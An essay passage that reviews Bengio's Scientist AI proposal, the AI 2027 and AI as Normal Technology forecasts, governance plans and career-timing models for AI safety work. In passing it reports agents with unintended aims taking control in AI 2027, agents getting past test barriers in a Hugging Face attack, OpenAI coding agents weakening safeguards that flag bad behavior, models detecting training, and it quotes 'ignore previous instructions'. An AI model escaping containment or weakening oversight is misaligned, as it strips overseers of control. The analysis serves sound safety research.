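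They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still favor them by accident, for instance if the properties that make a network easy to train also make it underestimate a certain risk. Eliminating the reward for steering removes the most obvious reason for C to be large, but it does not provide an estimate of C.

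The theorem measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, so it covers only dangers that the data reveal. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, an answer about it may pass both the guardrail and the theorem's test. The theorem also assumes that an ideal Predictor, one that matched the posterior exactly, would stay within the overall limit when used behind the guardrail. Developers would have to check this separately.

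Researchers could at least try to refute the argument by training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar penalties. Finding many would disprove the claim that R is small, but a search that found none would be inconclusive, particularly because random networks with a low penalty are extremely rare and hard to sample.

### Objections to the design

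One worry is that a capable system trained to be accurate would develop subgoals such as gaining resources or making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that such behavior would help the system only if training rewarded its effects. With a fixed dataset, making banks easier to predict in the future does not lower the system's current penalty. This is a strong reply to the claim that training would reward steering, but a weaker one to the possibility that goals arise as a by-product of learning to model people who have goals. For that case, the argument relies on R and C.

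A model's answers also may not reflect what it represents internally. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge." In the new design, the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. A false explanation should then conflict with other statements and raise the penalty. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal representations may have no equivalent in words.

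The Predictor might also not learn to distinguish what is true from what people say in areas with few recorded facts. The data could contain many chemistry measurements but hardly any direct facts about why a politician resigned. When asked about the politician's motives, the Predictor might just estimate what people would say. Bengio and colleagues point to the rule that the Explainer must always consider whether a claim is true, but they treat success in such areas as something to test. They don't promise convergence on the truth for moral questions.

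Yudkowsky argued in 2012, against earlier tool proposals, that a safe tool would still need a description of what people want. Scientist AI needs one to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think their definition can be imperfect because it is used only in the guardrail and the analysis, never as a training reward. This makes errors in the definition less dangerous, but the guardrail would still miss any harm that the definition omits.

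Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools is harder to answer. The reply is that a scaffold can search databases, run code and plan, as long as the Predictor never learns from the results of its actions. The complete system might then be competitive, but it would also be an agent, and the theorem covers only the Predictor.

### Exclusions and unbuilt parts

The safety argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse, such as a person using accurate answers to build a weapon. It also does not cover agents built around the Predictor. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have a program carry out each answer, much as a simple selection rule turned the chess classifier into a player. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests having a second copy of the system check such questions and answers,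 but says that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

The theorem also doesn't cover groups of interacting Predictors, a prior or dataset designed to produce harmful answers, or questions written to trick the system. Bengio and colleagues expect some resistance to tricks. For example, if a document contains "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives only a record that someone wrote those words. An attacker could get around this by corrupting the software that creates the records.

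Much of the system exists only as a list of requirements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not provide a finished method for turning raw text into labeled records, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed approximation methods only on short theories about particular subjects, using networks much smaller than the leading models.

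The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero's research does include an experiment from the same year on ordinary language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence was affected. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique developers sometimes use during training that switches off parts of a network. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training, which would make its behavior there a less reliable guide to its behavior in use. The result strengthens the case for seeking alternatives to current models, but the experiment did not test whether the Predictor would work.

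A more direct test would be to continue training an existing language model on labeled records toward the Bayesian target. Bengio and colleagues say this could show whether the approach improves safety and reasoning, but they want to train the final Predictor from scratch so that it does not inherit human drives.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes a short-term guardrail in case dangerous agents arrive before the full system is ready. Developers would adapt an existing language model to estimate the risk of an agent's proposed actions and block any whose risk exceeds a threshold. This guardrail would offer weaker assurances than the full system because the model would have learned by imitating people, but developers could build it much sooner.

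## Two forecasts of general agents and the plans drawn from them

Whether there is time to build something like Scientist AI depends on how soon highly capable general agents arrive. Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 differ greatly on this. In *AI 2027*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors describe agents that take over AI research and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within about a year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did.

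### How AI research could speed itself up

In the scenario Kokotajlo described in an interview with Lawfare, AI agents become better programmers than any person in early 2027. They speed up AI research enough for a company to automate the rest of the research process. According to the AI 2027 website, this leads to superintelligence by the end of that year.

The process is fast because each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Suppose three successive improvements would each take human researchers 12 months. If AI makes research 2 times faster during the first, 5 times during the second and 25 times during the third, the improvements take 6, 2.4 and 0.5 months, for a total of about 9 months instead of 36.

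These speeds are invented, and they assume that AI can accelerate every part of the work. If 3 of the 12 months instead go to something that stays slow, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the three improvements take 7.5, 4.8 and 3.4 months, or about 16 in all, and no later improvement can take less than 3. This is Amdahl's law again, and much of the dispute is about how large the slow part is. The scenario does include bottlenecks, since 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer make algorithms improve only about four times as fast.

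The danger in the story comes from the agents' goals. The company trains its agents on results, and a late version turns out to have aims nobody intended. In one ending, the company keeps using it to stay ahead of China, and AI systems eventually take control. In the other, the company slows down and switches to systems it can monitor better.

*Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. It says that Kokotajlo's median for the rapid acceleration had moved to 2028 by the time of publication, though 2027 was still the single most likely year, and that other members of the team had later medians.

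### Why the effects could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages, each with its own limits on its speed. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads.

Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a classifier from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor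 had already prescribed antibiotics, a shortcut much like relying on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays.

The number of users can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. With electricity, nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first central power station before productivity rose noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers.

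If these stages mostly follow one another, faster invention saves little time. Suppose a new method takes 5 years to invent, 5 to turn into products and 20 to spread. Making invention ten times faster cuts the total from 30 years to 25.5. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They argue that an agent trained for a single long-term objective will usually be ineffective in the real world rather than dangerous. A system that takes instructions too literally would fail in minor roles, so nobody would give it an important one.

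*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both the speed limits and the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The historical cases are good evidence about hospitals and factories, but weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use their own inventions immediately. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents' total working time was below that of its human researchers until June 2026, but 3.1 times as high by mid-August. The mechanism in *AI 2027* needs rapid adoption only inside AI companies, at least at first.

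The Hugging Face attack is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because it happened during a test. But their essay also recommends giving AI systems only the access they need and monitoring what they do, which might have prevented or limited the attack.

### What the forecasters have revised

In November 2025, members of the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They define strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies can develop such systems in a laboratory, and think the systems would need long experience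 in the real world, which would slow their development.

Both groups also thought that by 2027 or 2028, AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether agents can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. But they thought AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. The forecast for ARC-AGI-3 has largely come true already. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard software.

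The *AI 2027* team first moved its dates back and then moved them forward again.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Eli Lifland 2031, Thomas Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
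| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably in 2027 |

The median forecast was 2030, and Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

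The April revision changed the predicted date of an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead cite faster growth in the length of programming tasks that agents can complete. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a human three years. He also lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so the new date depended partly on his personal judgment of one model.

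By August, the team preferred a different method, which it describes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate:

u(t) = 1 + (u(0) − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where u(t) is the speedup after t months and d is the doubling time. If programmers are now 1.5 times as fast and d is six months, they will be 3 times as fast in a year and 9 times as fast in two. These inputs are invented. The method avoids having to decide what task length an automated coder must handle, but it still assumes that a recent trend will continue.

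The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

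If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point, a company would rather use only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI.

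This is important evidence, but it comes from one company. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation would mean that AI progresses only 1.08 times as fast. Most of the tests also have clear answers that a program can check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusions.

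Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position less. The joint statement quotes them as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI systems began to improve themselves recursively.

### What OpenAI's research agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) is directly relevant to the first step in the *AI 2027* mechanism. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

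| Task | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

The forecast in *AI 2027* has some support from the rate for shorter tasks, which doubled in seven months, and the rate for longer ones, which rose even faster. The median OpenAI researcher also said in a survey that they would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

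Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the uneven results as evidence for their forecast. An agent that fails at one task in a project may delay all the others, so the hardest tasks limit how fast the project moves. In its September report, OpenAI itself expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote.

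Projects usually consist of several tasks. If a project needs five consecutive tasks of two to four hours each, and success on each is independent, the chance that agents complete all five unaided rose from 0.23^5, or about 0.06%, to 0.46^5, or about 2%. That is a 32-fold improvement, but 98% of such projects would still need a person. Both sides can therefore cite the same data correctly, one for the growth in the success rate and the other for its level.

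The comparison with March is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now assign harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

An evaluation that METR published two days later supports part of each forecast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at programming. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended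 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. METR's results fit that argument, but agents have also improved quickly on the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index. The best way to distinguish the two forecasts would be to see whether success on research tasks that rely heavily on judgment starts to rise as fast as success on checkable ones.

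### Different milestones under the same name

Forecasts of general agents differ partly because forecasters use different definitions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. On November 25, 2026, according to the news site Digg, Legg provisionally gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

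| Forecast | What the AI must do | Does the definition require autonomous action? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it | Match people on exam questions in math, physics and computer science | No | 95% by 2040 |
| Legg | Typical human cognitive tasks | It says "agent", but the test is the range of tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace a company's human AI researchers | In practice, yes | Probably 2027 |
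| Joint statement, strong AGI | Match top humans at nearly everything, including acting autonomously | Yes, explicitly | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | In practice, yes | Median expert: 2050 |

Someone could agree with both Legg and the panel's median expert, because their forecasts concern different milestones. On Morris and colleagues' scale, Legg's milestone is close to "Competent" and the panel's is close to "Expert". The panel's milestone also requires success in every occupation, so one occupation that AI can't yet do, such as judging or diplomacy, could delay it for years. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive much earlier, because it has to replace people in only one field.

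The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The panel's forecasters assumed that the milestone would arrive this century. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of that, a median of 2050 under this assumption means only a 40% chance overall that it arrives by 2050. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but several current plans would do so.

Other statements about AGI are harder to compare. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that "we're there". The AGI Society notes that neither defined the term.

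Differing definitions do not fully explain the disagreement, because the joint statement uses a single definition of strong AGI and its authors still disagree about whether it could arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

### Plans for uncertain arrival

Both groups support outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, whatever the timeline. They also think it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid progress in secret. Their plans differ on how far to restrict powerful AI.

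Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They would put most defenses outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing use from a fraudulent one, but an email filter may catch the fraud. Companies that sell biological materials can also screen suspicious orders, whether or not the buyer used AI.

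They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few organizations, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. A single flaw could also affect many products if they all relied on one model. They would cautiously encourage open models, which anyone can download, but admit this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. This part of the plan is the hardest to reverse, because no government can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

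*AI 2027* agrees that outside controls help with weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this concern, since the agents got past the barriers around their test. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, other companies can also use AI to improve their defenses, and they have more time to do so if progress is slow.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favors measures that developers can deploy quickly, because powerful AI might arrive at short notice. Some improve training, such as by having AI systems help people find flaws in a model's answers. Others restrict and monitor the finished model in case training has failed. Unlike Scientist AI, these measures don't require a new kind of AI, but they may not work against capable agents. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal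 coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside tests and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a generation normally takes 180 days, the wait makes the cycle a third to a half longer. If AI research has become so fast that a generation takes 10 days, the wait makes the cycle 7 to 10 times as long. The wait therefore slows progress most when AI is speeding up AI research the most, which is the mechanism described in *AI 2027*.

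But a wait does not stop other research. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power it used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A developer could likewise spend a 90-day wait improving its methods with an older model, then move faster afterward. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has a different objection: according to Axios, he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

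On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported, a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average penalty per token from pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

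This measure tracks how well a model predicts text, but much of the danger comes from agents. Developers can make a model more capable through reinforcement learning or better software without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software alone can matter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

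The table judges how each plan would perform under short and long timelines.

| Plan | General agents within three years | General agents in twenty years | Main critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Helps, but hospitals, power grids and laws change too slowly for it to be enough | Strong, because defenses have time to improve and also help against other threats | The *AI 2027* authors, who expect outside controls to fail against superhuman AI |
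| Quickly deployable safeguards | The most practical start, though capable agents may get around them | Useful, but too narrow if they crowd out research on safer designs | Narayanan and Kapoor, who think defenses inside models are too easy to bypass |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Strong if it becomes law in time and rivals comply | Costs little, but adds little if each generation already takes years | Sacks, who calls the plan regulatory capture |
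| Agreed capability limits | Could prevent the most dangerous steps, but companies lack a suitable yardstick | More promising, because researchers have time to develop better measures | Kaplan, who thinks perplexity is easy to game |

Companies can adopt safeguards and governments can make their own countries more resilient without acting together. A delay or a capability limit works much less well if a rival abroad ignores it. Predd, Baker and colleagues at the research organization RAND argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that people will benefit from AI only if a global security architecture keeps relations among competitors stable. No such architecture exists for AI, and three years would be a short time to negotiate one.

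## Whether to study first or start work now

People also have to make career plans without knowing when AI will reach a given level. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) considers whether someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI should take a master's degree in public policy or go straight into an entry-level policy job.

The degree would last from January 2027 to December 2028, and the student would do no policy work during that time. Afterward, they would be 40% more effective each year than if they had started work immediately. This advantage would end after 2036, when the rest of their résumé would matter more. The example leaves out other changes in effectiveness over time, and tlevin calls it a dramatic oversimplification.

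### From one date to a range of dates

The simplest method is to pick one arrival date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world dramatically, and count the years of work before it. If the date is the end of 2033, someone who starts work in January 2027 has 7 years. Someone who studies for two years first has 5 years of work, each worth 1.4 years of work without the study. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two plans tie.

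Assuming a single arrival date means counting work in December 2033 as fully useful and work a month later as useless. When tlevin instead assigns probabilities to a range of arrival dates, getting the degree first is only slightly better than starting work now.

The next version of the question is when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of these decisions will come before AI reaches a milestone such as automating AI research, and others afterward, such as how to use its abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, estimates that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. He expects the technology itself sooner, with a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

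Starting work now captures 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. Studying first gives up the 15 points before 2029 but makes the next 45 worth 1.4 times as much, for a total of 63, which is 3 more than starting now. The last 40 points don't affect the comparison, because the degree has no effect after 2036.

### Adding leverage

Leverage is how much a given effort would change the outcome if a particular timeline turned out to be true. tlevin gives two reasons, both from Greenblatt, to think leverage is higher if AI arrives early. The first is neglectedness. If AI takes longer, many more people will work on its risks, probably including world leaders, so one more person will add less. The second is tractability. If AI arrives soon, people already know roughly which companies, countries and techniques will be involved, so they can aim their work more precisely.

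In the example, leverage is 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one third after that. Multiplying each period's importance by its leverage, and rescaling the results to add up to 100, gives:

| Period | Importance | Leverage | Importance after leverage | Start now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 34 |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 19 | 27 |
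| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 | No difference | No difference |
| Total | 100 | | 100 | 87 | 61 |

Starting now wins by a wide margin, even though the degree is as useful as before.

### The number that decides the answer

Let a be the importance of decisions before 2029, b the importance of those from 2029 to 2036, g the boost from the degree, and m the leverage before 2029. Starting now is better when

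m × a + b > (1 + g) × b

which simplifies to

m > g × b / a

With these inputs, the break-even value is 0.4 × 45 / 15 = 1.2, and starting now is better than getting the degree only above that value.

The evidence for a multiplier of 3 is very weak. tlevin adapted it from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says it may be "totally wrong". tlevin thinks the arguments for a higher number are about as good as those for a lower one. The multiplier could be less than half as large and starting now would still be better, but nobody has measured whether it is above 1.2.

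The other inputs matter too. The table below goes beyond tlevin's example by changing one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Tipping point for leverage before 2029 | Better plan if leverage is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | Start now |
| The degree's advantage never ends | 1.6 | Start now |
| The person's impact doubles from 2029 on either path, as they become more senior | 2.4 | Start now, narrowly |
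| The degree takes one year but is just as useful | 4 | Degree first, narrowly |

The last row assumes that the importance before 2029 is split equally between 2027 and 2028. A one-year course would then let the graduate work throughout 2028, when leverage is still high. Someone facing this choice might learn more by looking for a shorter course than by trying to refine the leverage estimate.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

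In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, Oxford senior researcher Toby Ord argues against planning for any single arrival date for transformative AI. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

Ord calculates that even under Kokotajlo's forecast, AI that matches top human experts has only a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, with 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore 65% of the probability.

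Planning over a wide range doesn't necessarily favor the degree. The presidential terms closely match tlevin's periods, so Kokotajlo's percentages can replace Greenblatt's. If the importance of decisions were proportional to those percentages, starting now would still score higher than the degree, 76 to 67, without adjusting for leverage.

Ord mainly worries that people will give up on projects that take years to produce results. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When he began *The Precipice*, his book about existential risks, he worried that AGI might be too close for it to matter. Many people who now work on those risks have told him that the book inspired them.

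Suppose a slow project would be worth V if it finished in time, a quick one is worth Q, and the chance that the slow one finishes too late is p. The slow project is better when

(1 − p) × V > Q

If p is 0.2, V has to be only 1.25 times Q. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Wiblin reports Ord's view that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value in this way. Ord considers that a small loss if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

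If leverage before 2029 is 3, the master's degree would have to make someone 100% more effective, not 40%, to match starting now. The degree offers nothing like that increase, but a rare chance to found an organization or a research field easily could. Ord also accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they consider timelines.

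A commenter on Ord's essay argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. Besides citing neglectedness and tractability, the commenter argued that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, so there is more risk to reduce. The commenter added that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. The argument about danger is weakened by the fact that a larger risk is not always easier to reduce. Another commenter doubted that work aimed at early arrival does little harm if AI comes later, because AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify advancing the technology themselves.

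The two sides disagree less about how the whole field should divide its effort. Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be putting too much of their effort into that scenario. tlevin thinks the field's current allocation may be close to what the leverage-weighted numbers imply.

### Whether short timelines have more leverage

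Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the leverage estimate itself in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. For work that aims to prevent a takeover,

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

People who compare timelines often consider only the first term. To estimate the second, MacAskill and Taylor imagined that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Every probability assumes that there is no takeover and that the earlier conditions in the list hold. These are their figures for the first two dates:

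| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding serious failures to reflect on values or reconcile different ones | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
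| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor estimates that the value for 2035 is about 30% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill estimates that it is a little over 50% higher. The main reason is that very rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Both rate 2045 below 2035, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then.

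Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. Early automation would offer more leverage only if it let the same researcher reduce the risk by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. This correction does not reverse the result for the master's degree. If tlevin's multiplier of 3 measures only the reduction in risk, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 leaves 2.0 to 2.3, still above 1.2.

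MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in their numbers. They describe several as "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Their estimates of the value itself differ by a factor of about five, largely because MacAskill is much less optimistic about who will hold power. They consider the formula more important than the numbers.

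Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. They think researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can do useful work immediately should probably focus on early arrival, when skilled people would be scarcer than money. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly. Slower progress might also give funders more time to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can still control. For work that aims to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, they tentatively suggest planning for dates around 2045.

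The person in tlevin's example is neither a funder nor an experienced policymaker, so the case for acting immediately is weaker for them. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, also thinks people should specialize. He wants people in leading AI companies and important government posts to concentrate on very early arrival and high-school students to concentrate on later dates, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. The third row of the earlier table shows this situation, where the tipping point rises to 2.4.

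### Keeping options open and working in sequence

Option value is the benefit of being able to change a plan as new evidence arrives. Delaney counts it as a reason to plan for AI arriving early, because people who do so will have time to change course if it arrives late, whereas people who plan for a late arrival may have no time to adjust if it arrives early.

The master's student has an option of this kind, which is to work first and study in 2029 and 2030. If importance is spread evenly within each period, those two years of study cost 12.5 points. The degree then makes the remaining 32.5 points worth 45.5, compared with 45 for someone who never studies. With the work from 2027 and 2028 included at a leverage of 3, the totals before rescaling are:

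| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Work in 2027 and 2028, then study | 90.5 |
| Work throughout | 90 |
| Study in 2027 and 2028, then work | 63 |

Starting work now leaves the person free to decide about the degree in 2029, when they will know more about how fast AI is advancing. tlevin notes that the degree is also fairly flexible, since it is quite useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed at later arrival is less flexible because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

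Some work can't be postponed in this way, because each step depends on the one before. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares this to a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one story before starting the next. Delaney suggests that some international agreements may be like this, and that movements need time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which includes many people concerned about AI, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At 20% a year, a group of 100 people would reach about 430 in eight years but only about 300 in six, so starting two years late would leave it about 30% smaller.

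It is less clear how early such work has to begin. In 2014, Ord was less sure of this argument than of his others, because examples from business suggested that starting a couple of years ahead was usually enough.

That essay also shows how much the advice depends on the deadline. A survey at the time gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. Ord therefore recommended that people first build skills, organizations and movements, and leave most research on specific risks until later. His examples of what to do early included a university degree. He thought that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades too soon, because it could easily address the wrong problem. This argument is weaker for someone who expects important decisions before 2029.

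Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early arrival somewhat stronger, and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's timeline. Under Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research, that is around early 2029, just after tlevin's student would graduate. The rule is convenient, but it again relies on a single date, and Delaney acknowledges that people should in theory weigh every timeline by its probability.

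### Dividing a research budget

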